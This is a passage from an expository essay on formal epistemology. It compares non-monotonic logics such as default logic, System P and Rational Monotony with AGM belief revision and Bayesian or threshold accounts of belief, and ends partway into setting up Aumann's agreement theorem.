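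The cautious reading can also lead Ann to accept a conclusion without accepting any of the claims that support it. Suppose Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are normally political. Then "Nixon is political" is in every extension, so Ann accepts it. But it follows from "dove" in one extension and from "hawk" in the other, and she accepts neither of those. Logicians call this a floating conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Horty thinks a person should accept floating conclusions when having an answer is valuable compared with the harm of being wrong, and avoid them when errors would be serious. This is sensible advice, though it makes what follows from Ann's information depend partly on what is at stake for her.

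### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat an argument. One is to rebut it by giving a reason to think its conclusion is false. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and you conclude that all swans are white. Then you see a black one in Australia. This rebuts your argument, although you still believe that every swan you saw earlier was white.

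A rebuttal can itself be defeasible. Suppose that instead of seeing a black swan, you hear from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You can no longer rely on Herbert's word, though Simon has given you no reason to doubt that Herbert said what he did. Simon has also given you no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck. In Pollock's terms, Simon has undercut the argument from Herbert's report.

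Pollock works out what you should now believe by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. The argument from Simon's remark is one of these, and it defeats the argument from Herbert's report. That leaves nothing against your original argument, so you may go back to believing that all swans are white. With Jones and Smith, each argument attacks the other, so there is no unattacked argument to start from, and Pollock treats both as defeated.

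The lamp that makes everything look grey is another undercutter, and it causes trouble for simple default rules as well as for Preservation. Suppose a woman follows the rule "if the wall looks grey and may be grey, conclude that it is grey". After she learns about the lamp, the rule still applies, because the wall may still be grey. To block the conclusion, someone has to add "the light is normal" to the rule's justification. Defenders of AGM give almost the same reply. Pollock complained that AI researchers' theories of defeasible reasoning were "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve" and couldn't handle all the kinds that people use. Default logic can handle undercutting if someone writes the right justifications, but they have to think of the lamp, or of normal light, in advance. In Pollock's theory nobody has to anticipate the lamp, because it gives rise to a separate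 argument against the inference.

### What should replace monotonicity?

By the late 1980s there were many non-monotonic systems and no agreed way to compare them. Kraus and colleagues pointed out that people had described non-monotonic reasoning almost entirely by its lack of monotonicity, and they wanted to know which properties it should have.

The models consist of possible worlds, some more normal than others. "From A, normally B" is true in a model if B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. A world counts as one of these if no other world where A is true is more normal. In the most normal worlds where Tweety is a bird, Tweety is not a penguin, so Ann withdraws her conclusion when she learns that Tweety is one.

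Kraus and colleagues call these preferential models. Unlike a plausibility order, the order in a preferential model may leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

They then proved that a consequence relation comes from some preferential model exactly when it obeys a set of rules called System P. There are several equivalent lists of the rules. This one has six:

| Rule | In symbols | An instance |
|---|---|---|
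| Reflexivity | A \|~ A | From "Tweety is a bird", normally Tweety is a bird |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If A and B are equivalent and A \|~ C, then B \|~ C | "Wet and cold" has the same normal consequences as "cold and wet" |
| Right Weakening | If A \|~ B and B entails C, then A \|~ C | Birds normally fly, so they normally fly or swim |
| And | If A \|~ B and A \|~ C, then A \|~ (B and C) | Birds normally fly and normally have wings, so they normally do both |
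| Or | If A \|~ C and B \|~ C, then (A or B) \|~ C | The party is normally great if John comes and normally great if Cathy comes, so it is normally great if at least one of them does |
| Cautious Monotony | If A \|~ B and A \|~ C, then (A and B) \|~ C | Rain is expected tonight and Fireball is expected to win tomorrow's race, so Fireball is still expected to win if it does rain |

A seventh rule, Cut, follows from these. If you expect rain, and you expect Fireball to win if it rains, you should expect Fireball to win. Together, Cut and Cautious Monotony ensure that learning something you already expected does not change your other conclusions.

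System P deals with penguins better than Reiter's two defaults did. Suppose Ann accepts that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally don't fly, and that birds normally fly. She can reason as follows:

1. By Cautious Monotony, something that is both a penguin and a bird normally doesn't fly.
2. So a bird normally satisfies "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly". Birds that are penguins normally satisfy this by step 1, and other birds satisfy it trivially, so Or covers both cases.
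3. Birds normally fly. By And and Right Weakening, birds are normally not penguins.

Step 1 already gives her the right answer about Tweety without her having to rank the rules. In the Nixon example, System P doesn't determine whether a Quaker Republican is a pacifist, but much the same reasoning does show that people are normally not both Quakers and Republicans.

The most direct recent criticism of System P concerns its And rule. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, considers a lottery that picks one number from 1, 2 and 3. The number is probably not 1 and probably not 2. If And were right, the number would probably be neither, so it would probably be 3. But 3 is as unlikely as the others. Billington concludes that no logic of plausible reasoning should contain And.

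He is right if "normally" means "more often than not". Kraus and colleagues mean something stronger, that the person is willing to jump to the conclusion. If the three outcomes are equally normal, then the number is 1 in one of the most normal worlds, so she doesn't conclude that it isn't 1. The same goes for the other two outcomes, so there are no conclusions for the And rule to combine. Pollock gives the same answer for a lottery with a million tickets. You have an argument that your ticket will lose, but you have equally good arguments that all the others will, and some ticket must win, so these arguments defeat one another. You may conclude only that your ticket is very unlikely to win. This preserves the And rule, but it means that a person can't believe outright that her ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Whether that is a problem depends on whether a high enough probability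 justifies belief.

### Cautious and rational monotony

System P keeps part of monotonicity, and Kraus and colleagues thought a rational person should keep more. The principles below differ in what Ann can add to a premise without losing a conclusion. In the examples, her premise is "Tweety is a bird" and her conclusion is "Tweety flies".

| Principle | What she can add | An addition it allows |
|---|---|---|
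| Monotonicity | Anything | Tweety is a penguin |
| Rational Monotony | Anything, unless she had concluded that it was false | Tweety lives in Edinburgh |
| Cautious Monotony | Anything she had already concluded was true | Tweety has wings |

Cautious Monotony is hard to object to, but default logic violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example, which we can fill in with a museum and a gallery. Suppose a tourist has two rules:

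- Assume that the museum is open.
- If the museum or the gallery is open, assume that the museum is closed.

With no other information, she has only one extension, in which the museum is open. She can deduce that the museum or the gallery is open, but she can't use the second rule because it conflicts with her conclusion that the museum is open. Now somebody tells her that the museum or the gallery is open, which she already believed. Since this is now one of her facts, she can start with the second rule and get another extension, in which the museum is closed. On the cautious reading, she no longer believes that the museum is open.

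These are odd rules for anyone to have, but default logic allows them. Hearing something she already believed shouldn't have made her give up any other belief, so this seems to be a defect in Reiter's system rather than a discovery about good reasoning.

Rational Monotony is more controversial. The main argument for it is that System P is very weak without it. From "birds normally fly", Ann can't derive that birds in Edinburgh normally fly, because in some preferential models the Edinburgh birds are exceptions. With Rational Monotony, she can still conclude that Tweety flies after learning that Tweety lives in Edinburgh, unless she had expected Tweety not to live there.

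Kraus and colleagues also defend the principle directly. They argue that if you expect a party to be great, but don't expect it to be great if Peter comes, then you should expect Peter not to come. If you thought he might well turn up, it would be hard to be so confident about the party.

Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, went further and argued that any reasonable system of non-monotonic inference should satisfy Rational Monotony. They proved that adding it to System P amounts to ranking worlds by how normal they are, with ties allowed. They also described rational closure, a way of filling in the gaps in a person's rules that in effect makes every world as normal as the rules permit. With rational closure, Ann can conclude that birds in Edinburgh fly.

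But Ann can't conclude that Tweety the penguin has wings if her rules are that birds normally fly, birds normally have wings, and penguins are birds that normally don't fly. Any penguin that can't fly already breaks one rule about birds, so it can't be on the top level. On the next level down, penguins without wings are as normal as penguins with them. Lehmann and Magidor acknowledge that exceptional classes don't inherit properties in this way. Reiter's default logic does better here because the defaults about wings and flying are separate, so Ann can use the one about wings even when she can't use the one about flying.

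*Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) describes a case where Stalnaker thinks the rule fails. Suppose you believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. You then learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. You no longer know whether they were both Italian or both French, but you still think Satie was French. You also can't rule out any more that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. By Rational Monotony, if you learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, you should go on believing that Satie was French. But all three would then have the same nationality, and Stalnaker thinks you should no longer be sure which.

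You could object that all three were probably French, because then you were wrong only about Verdi, whereas if they were all Italian you were wrong about both Bizet and Satie. This works if you were about equally sure of each composer. But if you can't say whether you were surer about Verdi than about the other two put together, you have no reason to call "all French" more normal than "all Italian", less normal, or equally normal. A model that must arrange worlds in levels can't represent this, but a preferential model can, because it can leave the two worlds unranked. So Rational Monotony seems reasonable for people who can compare all the possibilities, but not required of everyone.

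A recent system for reasoning with weighted rules supports the same point. In an example from *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), typical birds fly, and nothing implies that typical birds aren't black and white. By Rational Monotony, typical black-and-white birds should then fly. In the system, they don't have to, because a penguin can be among the most typical black-and-white birds. This seems sensible, since black-and-white coloring is unsurprising in a bird but still hints that it might be a penguin.

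### Translating between the two views

In 1991 David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed reading "from A, normally B" as "on learning A, she comes to believe B". If Ann's initial belief set is K, then

B ∈ K ∗ A exactly when A |~ B

Here K stays fixed while A varies. On the left, Ann revises her beliefs and keeps her logic deductive. On the right, she draws a defeasible conclusion from A, using K as background.

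Under this translation, many of the AGM postulates become familiar rules. Success becomes Reflexivity, since believing A after learning it means that A |~ A. Extensionality becomes Left Logical Equivalence, and Closure becomes Right Weakening together with And. AGM's two further postulates require, among other things, Rational Monotony. If B is consistent with what Ann believes after learning A, she keeps all those beliefs if she learns "A and B" instead. When A is trivial, something she would accept without any evidence, this is Preservation.

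The models match too. Lehmann and Magidor's worlds in levels are the same structure as Grove's plausibility order. The match needs one small adjustment, because System P lets a person refuse to consider a possibility at all. Kraus and colleagues suggest that most people would be willing to infer anything from "I am the Queen of England", even a contradiction. AGM's Consistency postulate forbids this for any statement that could be true.

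So for a single piece of news, someone who follows AGM and someone who follows System P with Rational Monotony can agree about everything they should believe. They also face the same counterexamples, which therefore give no reason to prefer one view to the other. The manager who stops believing that either Nogot or Havit owns a Ford violates both Rational Monotony and Preservation, and Stalnaker's example of the composers is as much a problem for AGM as for Lehmann and Magidor.

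The remaining dispute is partly about words. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Expectations Orderings, and Conceptual Spaces*, start from earlier results showing that one can model non-monotonic inference with ordinary deductive consequence plus an order on a person's expectations. Harman could say he meant all along that the logic is deductive and that the order belongs to a theory of how people change their minds. A non-monotonic logician could answer that the order counts as logic because it governs what Ann may infer. Stalnaker thought it a real philosophical problem to say what a non-monotonic consequence relation is supposed to capture, but what Ann should believe about Tweety doesn't depend on the answer.

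One difference between the two views is that many non-monotonic systems have no counterpart in AGM. Default logic violates Cautious Monotony, which every AGM revision satisfies, and System P is weaker than AGM because it doesn't require Rational Monotony. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) uses the same translation to study a way of deriving beliefs from probabilities. The resulting logic keeps strong forms of monotonicity but fails even mild forms of reasoning by cases, so it lies outside the main systems. Anyone who thinks good reasoning sometimes works in one of these ways can't treat the two views as equivalent.

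*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, reports that researchers have described belief revision and non-monotonic inference both as "two sides of the same coin", in Gärdenfors's phrase, and as answers to different problems. In the second description, non-monotonic logic is for drawing tentative conclusions from incomplete information, and revision is for changing one's commitments when new facts come in.

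Ann's duck shows why both descriptions are partly right. As long as everything her friend says is true, she can keep adding it to her facts without removing any, and use her default rules to draw conclusions. But suppose the friend takes back the report that Tweety is a duck. If Ann adds "Tweety is not a duck" to her facts, they contradict each other, and in Reiter's logic she then has a single extension, which contains every statement. To avoid this, she has to remove "Tweety is a duck" from her facts, which requires a theory of how to revise premises.

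## The case for using probabilities instead

When Ann used probabilities, her confidence that Tweety flies fell and then rose again, and she didn't need a special logic or a way to choose which premises to give up. Bayesians think that rational opinions are probabilities and that people should update them by conditionalization. They see little need for a separate theory of withdrawing conclusions, because conditionalization already explains both falls and rises in confidence.

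Conditionalization also covers repeated changes of mind, for which AGM needed extra postulates. Ann conditionalizes again on each new report. The order of the reports makes no difference, because she always ends up with the worlds that fit all of them, with their probabilities in the original proportions.

### Certainty is permanent

There is one kind of opinion that conditionalization never changes. If A has probability 1 and E has a probability above 0, then A still has probability 1 after a person learns E:

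1. P(not-A and E) ≤ P(not-A) = 0, so P(A and E) = P(E).
2. P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

So certainty is monotonic even for a Bayesian. Each conditionalization also adds a new certainty, because E itself then has probability 1. Suppose Ann conditionalizes on "Tweety swims", and then her friend admits he looked at the wrong bird and says that Tweety doesn't swim. "Tweety doesn't swim" now has probability 0 for Ann, so conditionalizing on it would mean dividing by 0, whereas AGM at least defines how to revise a belief that news contradicts.

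A Bayesian can reply that Ann conditionalized on the wrong thing. She learned that her friend *said* Tweety swims, which is still true after the friend takes it back. Goodman and Salow defend this sort of reply in *Belief revision normalized*, arguing that people can learn only what is true, so nobody learns one thing and then another that contradicts it. On their view, the large literature on how to revise beliefs in response to contradictory reports is about a pseudo-problem.

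This works for Ann's friend, but it requires Ann to have probabilities for what the friend would say in each possible world, including anything the friend might say by mistake. Ann could also have misheard. Goodman and Salow grant that people misperceive and misremember, and treat the assumption that a person's evidence is always clear to her as a useful idealization.

### Making certainty reversible

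The simplest remedy is never to be certain of anything that could be false. Probabilities that follow this policy are called regular. But a regular prior doesn't stay regular, since conditionalizing on E raises the probability of E to 1. Regularity is also impossible in some cases with infinitely many possibilities. Bruno de Finetti imagined God picking a whole number at random, with no number more likely than any other. Each number must then have probability 0, because giving every number the same positive probability would make the total exceed 1. If God reveals the number, conditionalization gives no answer.

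Richard Jeffrey offered a rule for experiences that leave a person unsure. Suppose that exactly one of the statements A₁, A₂ and so on is true, and that an experience changes Ann's probabilities for them to p₁, p₂ and so on. Her new probability for B is then

P′(B) = p₁ × P(B given A₁) + p₂ × P(B given A₂) + …

Suppose Ann half-hears her friend on a bad phone line, and her probability that Tweety swims rises from 0.25 to 0.9. In her original table, Tweety flies with probability 0.40 if it swims and about 0.93 if it doesn't. Her new probability that it flies is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.93, or about 0.45. If a clearer call lowers her probability that it swims back to 0.25, her probability that it flies returns to 0.80 by the same formula.

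Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine where the 0.9 comes from, which is a large part of what one would want to know about uncertain evidence. It also can't undo existing certainties. If B starts with probability 1, it has probability 1 given each of the A's, so the weighted sum is also 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* mentions another objection, from Jonathan Weisberg, about what he calls perceptual undermining. In the grey wall example, a woman initially thinks the wall's colour has nothing to do with the kind of lamp in the room. She looks, and her probability that the wall is grey rises to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule doesn't change her probabilities *given* that the wall is grey, or *given* that it isn't, so colour and lamp remain unconnected. When she later learns that the lamp makes everything look grey, her probability stays at 0.9, although she has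 lost her reason for it.

She could avoid this by applying the rule to combinations of colour and lamp. But then she would have to think of the lamp in advance, which was also the problem with default rules.

A more thorough remedy is to stop defining conditional probabilities by division and take them as basic. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both worked out versions of this idea in 1955. Popper functions give a probability for A given B even when B has probability 0. In Rényi's version, a person has a family of possible pieces of information, and a probability distribution p_G for each piece of information G in the family. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, who prove an agreement theorem for such families, state two conditions for the case of finitely many worlds:

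- **Concentration:** p_G(G) = 1.
- **Chain rule:** p_G(E) = p_G(F) × p_F(E), whenever E is part of F and F is part of G.

If F has a positive probability given G, dividing both sides of the chain rule by that probability gives ordinary conditionalization. If F has probability 0 given G, both sides are 0 whatever p_F is, so the chain rule does not determine p_F.

Ann was at first certain that Tweety was one of four birds. She can also hold that *if* it is none of the four, it is an ostrich with probability 0.9 and a bat with probability 0.1. She gives "none of the four" probability 0, but she has probabilities to use if she learns that it is true. Her probability that Tweety is a bird would then fall from 1 to 0.9.

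These families of distributions are similar to AGM revision. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a probabilistic form of AGM in which a person has one distribution for each piece of information she might receive, and believes whatever is true in every world to which the relevant distribution gives positive probability. The distributions for surprising information serve the same purpose as the lower levels of a plausibility order.

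Such families also share a weakness with AGM. William Harper and Wolfgang Spohn objected that they lack a complete account of change. After Ann learns that Tweety is none of the four birds, she has new probabilities, but the theory doesn't give her a full new set of fallbacks. If her friend then says Tweety was one of the four after all, she needs more than the theory provides to update her probabilities again. Spohn's alternative, ranking theory, replaces probabilities with whole-number degrees of disbelief and has a rule for getting each new ranking from the last.

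### Do we need plain beliefs at all?

So far Ann has had only probabilities, and some Bayesians would add nothing more. Jeffrey thought that Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the approach, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief and used it to nourish a better one.

Harman took the opposite view. He thought people have very few explicit probabilities and can reason only with explicit attitudes. Believing one thing more strongly than another might just mean finding it harder to give up.

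Julia Staffel's marble example is a problem for that suggestion. Suppose you draw 20 marbles from an enormous jar and 19 are black, so you are about 95% confident that any given later marble will be black. If you had drawn a million and 900,000 were black, you would be only about 90% confident, but further draws would barely change your confidence. Harman could answer that in both cases you simply believe something about the proportions in the jar.

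People say they believe things, so most writers look for a rule connecting belief to probability. The simplest rule is that believing something means giving it probability 1. Peter Gärdenfors proved that someone who follows this rule and conditionalizes satisfies the AGM postulates whenever conditionalization is defined. But this result is modest, because new information with a positive probability can't contradict anything the person is certain of, so they only ever add beliefs.

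The rule also makes belief too strong. A person who believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States would have to accept a bet that wins her a dollar if he was and costs her a million if he wasn't. She could also never change her mind about this by conditionalizing.

### Believing what is probable enough

A more natural view is that people believe whatever is probable enough. Richard Foley called this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Suppose Ann accepts any statement with a probability of at least 90%. She knows of 100 birds, 95 of which fly. Eleven of the 100 live on an island, including all five that don't fly. Somebody picks one of the 100 at random and calls it Tweety.

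| Statement | Birds | Probability | Does Ann accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety flies | 95 of 100 | 95% | Yes |
| Tweety is not from the island | 89 of 100 | 89% | No |
| Tweety flies, given that it is from the island | 6 of 11 | 55% | No |

Ann accepts that Tweety flies, and she does not accept that it isn't from the island. Under Rational Monotony, she should therefore still believe that it flies if she learns that it is from the island. But learning this should lower her confidence that it flies to 55%, so she withdraws the belief.

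This seems to be the right response, and it needs no hidden assumptions about normal birds. The manager who stopped believing that Nogot or Havit owns a Ford can defend herself the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which the probability is 60% that the first person owns the car, 30% that the second does and 10% that neither does. With a threshold of 80%, she believes that one of them owns it, since the probability is 90%. Once she rules out the first person, the probability that the second owns it is 30/40, or 75%, which is below the threshold.

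The threshold rule even violates Cautious Monotony. Suppose 90 of 100 birds fly and 90 sing, and all ten silent birds fly. Ann accepts that Tweety flies and that it sings. Somebody then tells her that Tweety flies, which she already believed. Only 80 of the 90 birds that fly also sing. That is 89%, which is below the threshold, so she stops believing that Tweety sings.

At least she won't go from believing that it sings to believing that it doesn't. Suppose she believed p and q, and on learning p came to believe not-q. With a threshold of t, "p and not-q" must have had a probability of at least t × t. But it can't have been more probable than not-q, which had a probability of at most 1 − t because she believed q. So t² would have to be at most 1 − t, which is impossible once t is above about 0.62.

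### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg found the best-known problem with the threshold rule in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Ann's threshold is 90%, so she believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. If she may combine her beliefs, she must believe that every ticket will lose, even though she also believes that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 100%.

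Kyburg concluded that people shouldn't always conjoin their beliefs. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) examines when they safely can, and describes a way of revising threshold beliefs that is closely related to Jeffrey's rule. But if Ann has to check before conjoining two beliefs, plain beliefs are much less useful to her.

Others tried to exclude only the troublesome beliefs. Pollock, Sharon Ryan and Igor Douven each proposed, roughly, that high probability is enough for belief unless the statement belongs to a set that undermines itself, as the 100 statements about losing tickets do. Kevin Korb showed in 1992 that this excludes almost everything. Take "Tweety flies", at 95%, and add these statements:

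- Either Tweety doesn't fly or ticket 1 will lose.
- Either Tweety doesn't fly or ticket 2 will lose.
- And so on, for all 100 tickets.

Each of these is at least 99% probable. Together with "Tweety flies", they imply that every ticket will lose. So "Tweety flies" also belongs to a self-undermining set, and the same argument applies to any statement that is less than certain.

Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, lists merely statistical evidence as a further difficulty. Suppose a bus hit your parked car overnight. If one company runs 90% of the buses in the area, you might be 90% confident that one of its buses hit the car. You might be equally confident if two companies ran the same number of buses and an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time named one of them. Lara Buchak argues that you may believe the eyewitness but shouldn't form a belief from the statistics alone, and courts tend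 to agree. If she is right, no rule based only on probabilities can fully explain when you should believe something, however well it handles lotteries.

### Adams and near-certainty

Ernest Adams avoided fixed thresholds. In his account, a conclusion follows from premises about what is normally the case if we can make the conclusion as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. For example, if B and C each have at most a 1% chance of failing given A, then "B and C" has at most a 2% chance of failing given A. We can make this combined risk as small as we like by making the two individual risks small enough, so the And rule holds.

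With 100 lottery tickets, the risks add up to 100%, so Ann has no assurance that all the tickets will lose. To be 90% sure, by adding up the risks, that 100 statements are all true, she would need each to be 99.9% probable, and no ticket in this lottery is that likely to lose.

Cautious Monotony holds as well. If the probability that a bird doesn't fly is at most d, and so is the probability that it doesn't sing, then the probability that a flying bird doesn't sing is at most d / (1 − d). When d is 10%, this bound is about 11%, which is why Ann lost a belief at the 90% threshold. The difference between d and d / (1 − d) disappears as d shrinks.

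*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* notes that Adams's early work contained a probabilistic interpretation of System P. This interpretation doesn't support Rational Monotony, and because it deals only with what happens as probabilities approach 1, it can't determine whether Ann should believe something that is 95% probable.

### Leitgeb and stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb kept a threshold but required statements to be stable, meaning that their probability stays above the threshold after a person learns anything consistent with them. In his 2013 version, the person believes the strongest stable statement and everything that follows from it. Her beliefs are then always consistent, and she may conjoin them. She never has to give one up when she learns something consistent with them, so Rational Monotony holds.

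She does have to give up the Or rule. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* describes drawing a ball from an urn with four red balls, three green and three blue, using a threshold of one half.

- If she learns that it is green, she believes that it isn't blue.
- If she learns that it isn't green, red has a probability of 4/7, so she believes that it is red, and therefore not blue.
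- Before she learns either, she does *not* believe that it isn't blue. "Red or green" starts at 70%, but would drop to exactly one half if she learned that the ball was green or blue.

So she would believe the ball isn't blue whichever answer she got to the question about green, but she doesn't believe it yet. That is hard to defend, since she can work out in advance that either answer would lead her to this belief.

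Leitgeb's condition can also leave people with hardly any beliefs. In a case from Kelly and Lin, a doctor thinks her patient has a 1/2 chance of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. She is over 99.9% sure that he will die within a year. But suppose she believed that he would live at most *n* months, and then learned that he had reached month *n*. The probability that he would live no longer would be exactly one half, and the condition requires more than one half. The same argument works for every *n*, so she can't believe that he will die within a year, or by any later date. Yet if she moves a little probability from the third month to the first, she may believe that he will be dead within two months.

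In his 2017 book, Leitgeb relaxed the rule, so that a person's strongest belief must be stable but need not be the strongest stable statement available. The relaxed rule allows AGM revision, though the probability she requires for belief may have to change as she learns. It also doesn't settle what she should do. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), stability at one time doesn't fully determine when to keep a belief while learning, even if a person's beliefs meet the condition both before and after.

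### Lin and Kelly's odds

Suppose Ann revises her plain beliefs during the day as news comes in. At night, she conditionalizes on all of that news and works out from her new probabilities what to believe. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly wanted the two sets of beliefs to match, which they call tracking. They proved that no rule for forming beliefs from probabilities that meets some modest conditions lets AGM revision track conditionalization.

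Lin and Kelly's own rule compares possibilities in pairs. A person rules out a possibility if some other is more than, say, ten times as probable. Conditionalizing doesn't change the odds between the possibilities that remain, so she gets the same result whether she revises her beliefs directly or revises her probabilities and applies the rule again. The rule yields exactly System P, including Or, but not Rational Monotony. Given their conditions, no rule that tracks conditionalization can satisfy both.

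With odds of five to one, the rule handles the Ford example well. At first the manager can rule out "neither", because the first person owning the car is six times as likely. After she eliminates the first person, the second person owning it is only three times as likely as "neither". She can no longer rule out "neither", so she stops believing that one of them owns the car.

But the rule sets no minimum probability for belief. Goodman and Salow imagine a computer that has a one in 100,000 chance of not turning on. If it does turn on, it will display a random ten-digit number. Each number has a chance of only about one in ten billion, so the computer is roughly 100,000 times as likely to stay off as to display any particular number. If Ann treats each number as a separate possibility, she must conclude that the computer won't turn on, even if the rule requires odds of 10,000 to one before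 she can dismiss a possibility.

Lin and Kelly could tell her to consider only two possibilities, that it turns on and that it doesn't. That gives the right answer here. In other cases, though, evidence can change the odds between such broad possibilities without ruling either out, and the rule then no longer satisfies some of the logical principles that made it appealing.

### Goodman and Salow's questions

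Suppose a bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and repeat. If people can learn from experience at all, there must be some draw after which you may first believe that the bag has more red. That ball must have been red. The next ball is black, which you had no reason to rule out, since even a bag with six red balls is 40% black. But a red ball multiplies the odds that the bag has more red by 1.2 and a black one multiplies them by 0.8, so together they multiply the odds by 0.96. Your evidence is now slightly weaker than it was before the red ball, when it was too weak to justify the belief, so you should withdraw the belief.

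This is Goodman and Salow's main case against Preservation. It seems stronger than the Ford and composer examples because any gradual inquiry can reach such a point. They criticize AGM for not separating a person's evidence, which only accumulates, from the beliefs she bases on it, which she may later give up.

In *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023), a person's beliefs are always relative to a question. She lists the possible answers from most to least probable, keeping ties together, and goes down the list until the combined probability of the answers so far reaches her threshold. She believes that the true answer is one of those. Everything she believes then meets the threshold, and she may also believe any conjunction of her beliefs.

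The island birds show how this differs from the other rules when the question is both where Tweety lives and whether it flies. The possible answers are that Tweety is a mainland bird that flies (89%), an island bird that flies (6%) or an island bird that doesn't (5%).

| Rule | Does Ann believe that Tweety flies? | That it isn't from the island? | That it flies, once she learns it is from the island? |
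|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Leitgeb's 2013 rule, at 90% | No | No | No |
| Lin and Kelly, at ten to one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goodman and Salow, at 90% | Yes | No | No |

Leitgeb's rule prevents Ann from believing that Tweety flies, because the probability of that belief could fall to 55%. Under Lin and Kelly's rule, she rules out the island, since the mainland fliers outnumber each of the other groups by more than ten to one. Goodman and Salow's rule gives the same results as the threshold rule here, including the violation of Rational Monotony, but it doesn't lead to contradictions in lotteries. All the tickets are equally likely to win, so if the question is which ticket will win, she can't rule out any of them.

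Their rule has odd results of its own. Suppose somebody will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, the question is how many flips that will take, and Ann's threshold is 99%. The probability that it will take at most six flips is 63/64, or 98.4%, and the probability that it will take at most seven is 127/128, or 99.2%. So she believes that it will take at most seven. Then she learns that it did take at most seven. The probability that it took at most six is now 126/127, again 99.2%, so she comes to believe that it took at most six.

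She has gained a belief by learning something she already believed, which violates Cut. Stranger still, she came to believe that it didn't take exactly seven flips even though her probability for this fell slightly, from 127/128 to 126/127. Reasoning by cases also fails, because she would have believed the same thing if she had learned instead that it took *more* than seven flips.

Goodman and Salow accept these results. They reply that Ann has stronger evidence once she learns what she had only inferred, so she may infer more. This is a reasonable defence of violating Cut, but it is still strange to adopt a belief just as it becomes less probable.

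For some questions, evidence consistent with a belief can even reverse it. Ann holds a deck that is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. If the question is only whether the deck is ordinary, and her threshold for belief is 85%, she believes that it is. She then draws an ace of spades, which is consistent with her belief because an ordinary deck contains one. But the probability that the deck is all aces of spades is now just over 85%, so she believes that instead.

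In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow go further and let the question depend on a person's evidence, in which case even Cautious Monotony can fail. They advise logicians to look for idealizations that work well in particular kinds of cases instead of belief revision rules that have no exceptions.

The account does not yet explain what makes one question the right one, so it gives no single answer about whether Ann believes the computer will turn on. She believes it will if the question is whether it will turn on, but has no belief either way if the question is what the screen will show, even though her probabilities are the same in both cases.

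## The agreement theorem and what it holds fixed

Two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things will often end up with different opinions. Their disagreement can last only as long as it is not completely out in the open. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the following:

Suppose two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them that the first gives an event A probability q₁ and the second gives it probability q₂. Then q₁ = q₂.

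The two people need not have the same evidence, or any idea what the other's evidence is. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" given the right framework, and the proof is short. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what the two people know.

### What each person knows

An information partition divides the possible worlds into cells so that each world is in exactly one cell. A person learns which cell contains the actual world but can't tell apart the worlds within it.

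Suppose a friend hides a ring in one of nine numbered boxes, and Ann and Bob think each box equally likely. The friend tells Ann whether the ring is in boxes 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. He tells Bob whether it is in boxes 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. The ring is in box 1, so Ann's cell, the set of boxes her hint leaves possible, is {1, 2, 3}, and Bob's is {1, 2, 3, 4}.

In this framework, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world in her cell. Ann knows that the ring is not in box 4, and Bob doesn't. Three things follow:

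- Whatever she knows is true, because the actual world is always in her cell.
- If she knows something, she knows that she knows it, because she would have the same cell in every world she thinks possible.
- If she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't, for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) notes that, conversely, anyone whose knowledge has these three properties, and who draws every logical consequence of what she knows, has an information partition. These assumptions are strong idealizations, since real people are sometimes wrong about what they know and often don't realize that they don't know something.

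The event that the ring is in box 3 or box 4 has a prior probability of 2/9. Ann's cell contains three boxes, including box 3 but not box 4, so her posterior is 1/3. Bob's cell contains four boxes, including both 3 and 4, so his posterior is 1/2.

Ann can work out Bob's posterior only because she knows how his hints depend on where the ring is. Aumann argued that assuming this knowledge doesn't make the theorem less general, because a full description of a world includes what each person learns in it. If Ann weren't sure whether Bob had received a hint, we could split each box into two worlds, one where he did and one where he didn't. This works, but it can require an enormous number of worlds.

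### Common knowledge

Before either of them speaks, Ann and Bob know each other's posteriors. Ann knows that Bob's hint was "1–4", so she knows that his posterior is 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Ann's hint was "1–3" or "4–6", but her posterior would be 1/3 in either case. So they both know that they disagree.

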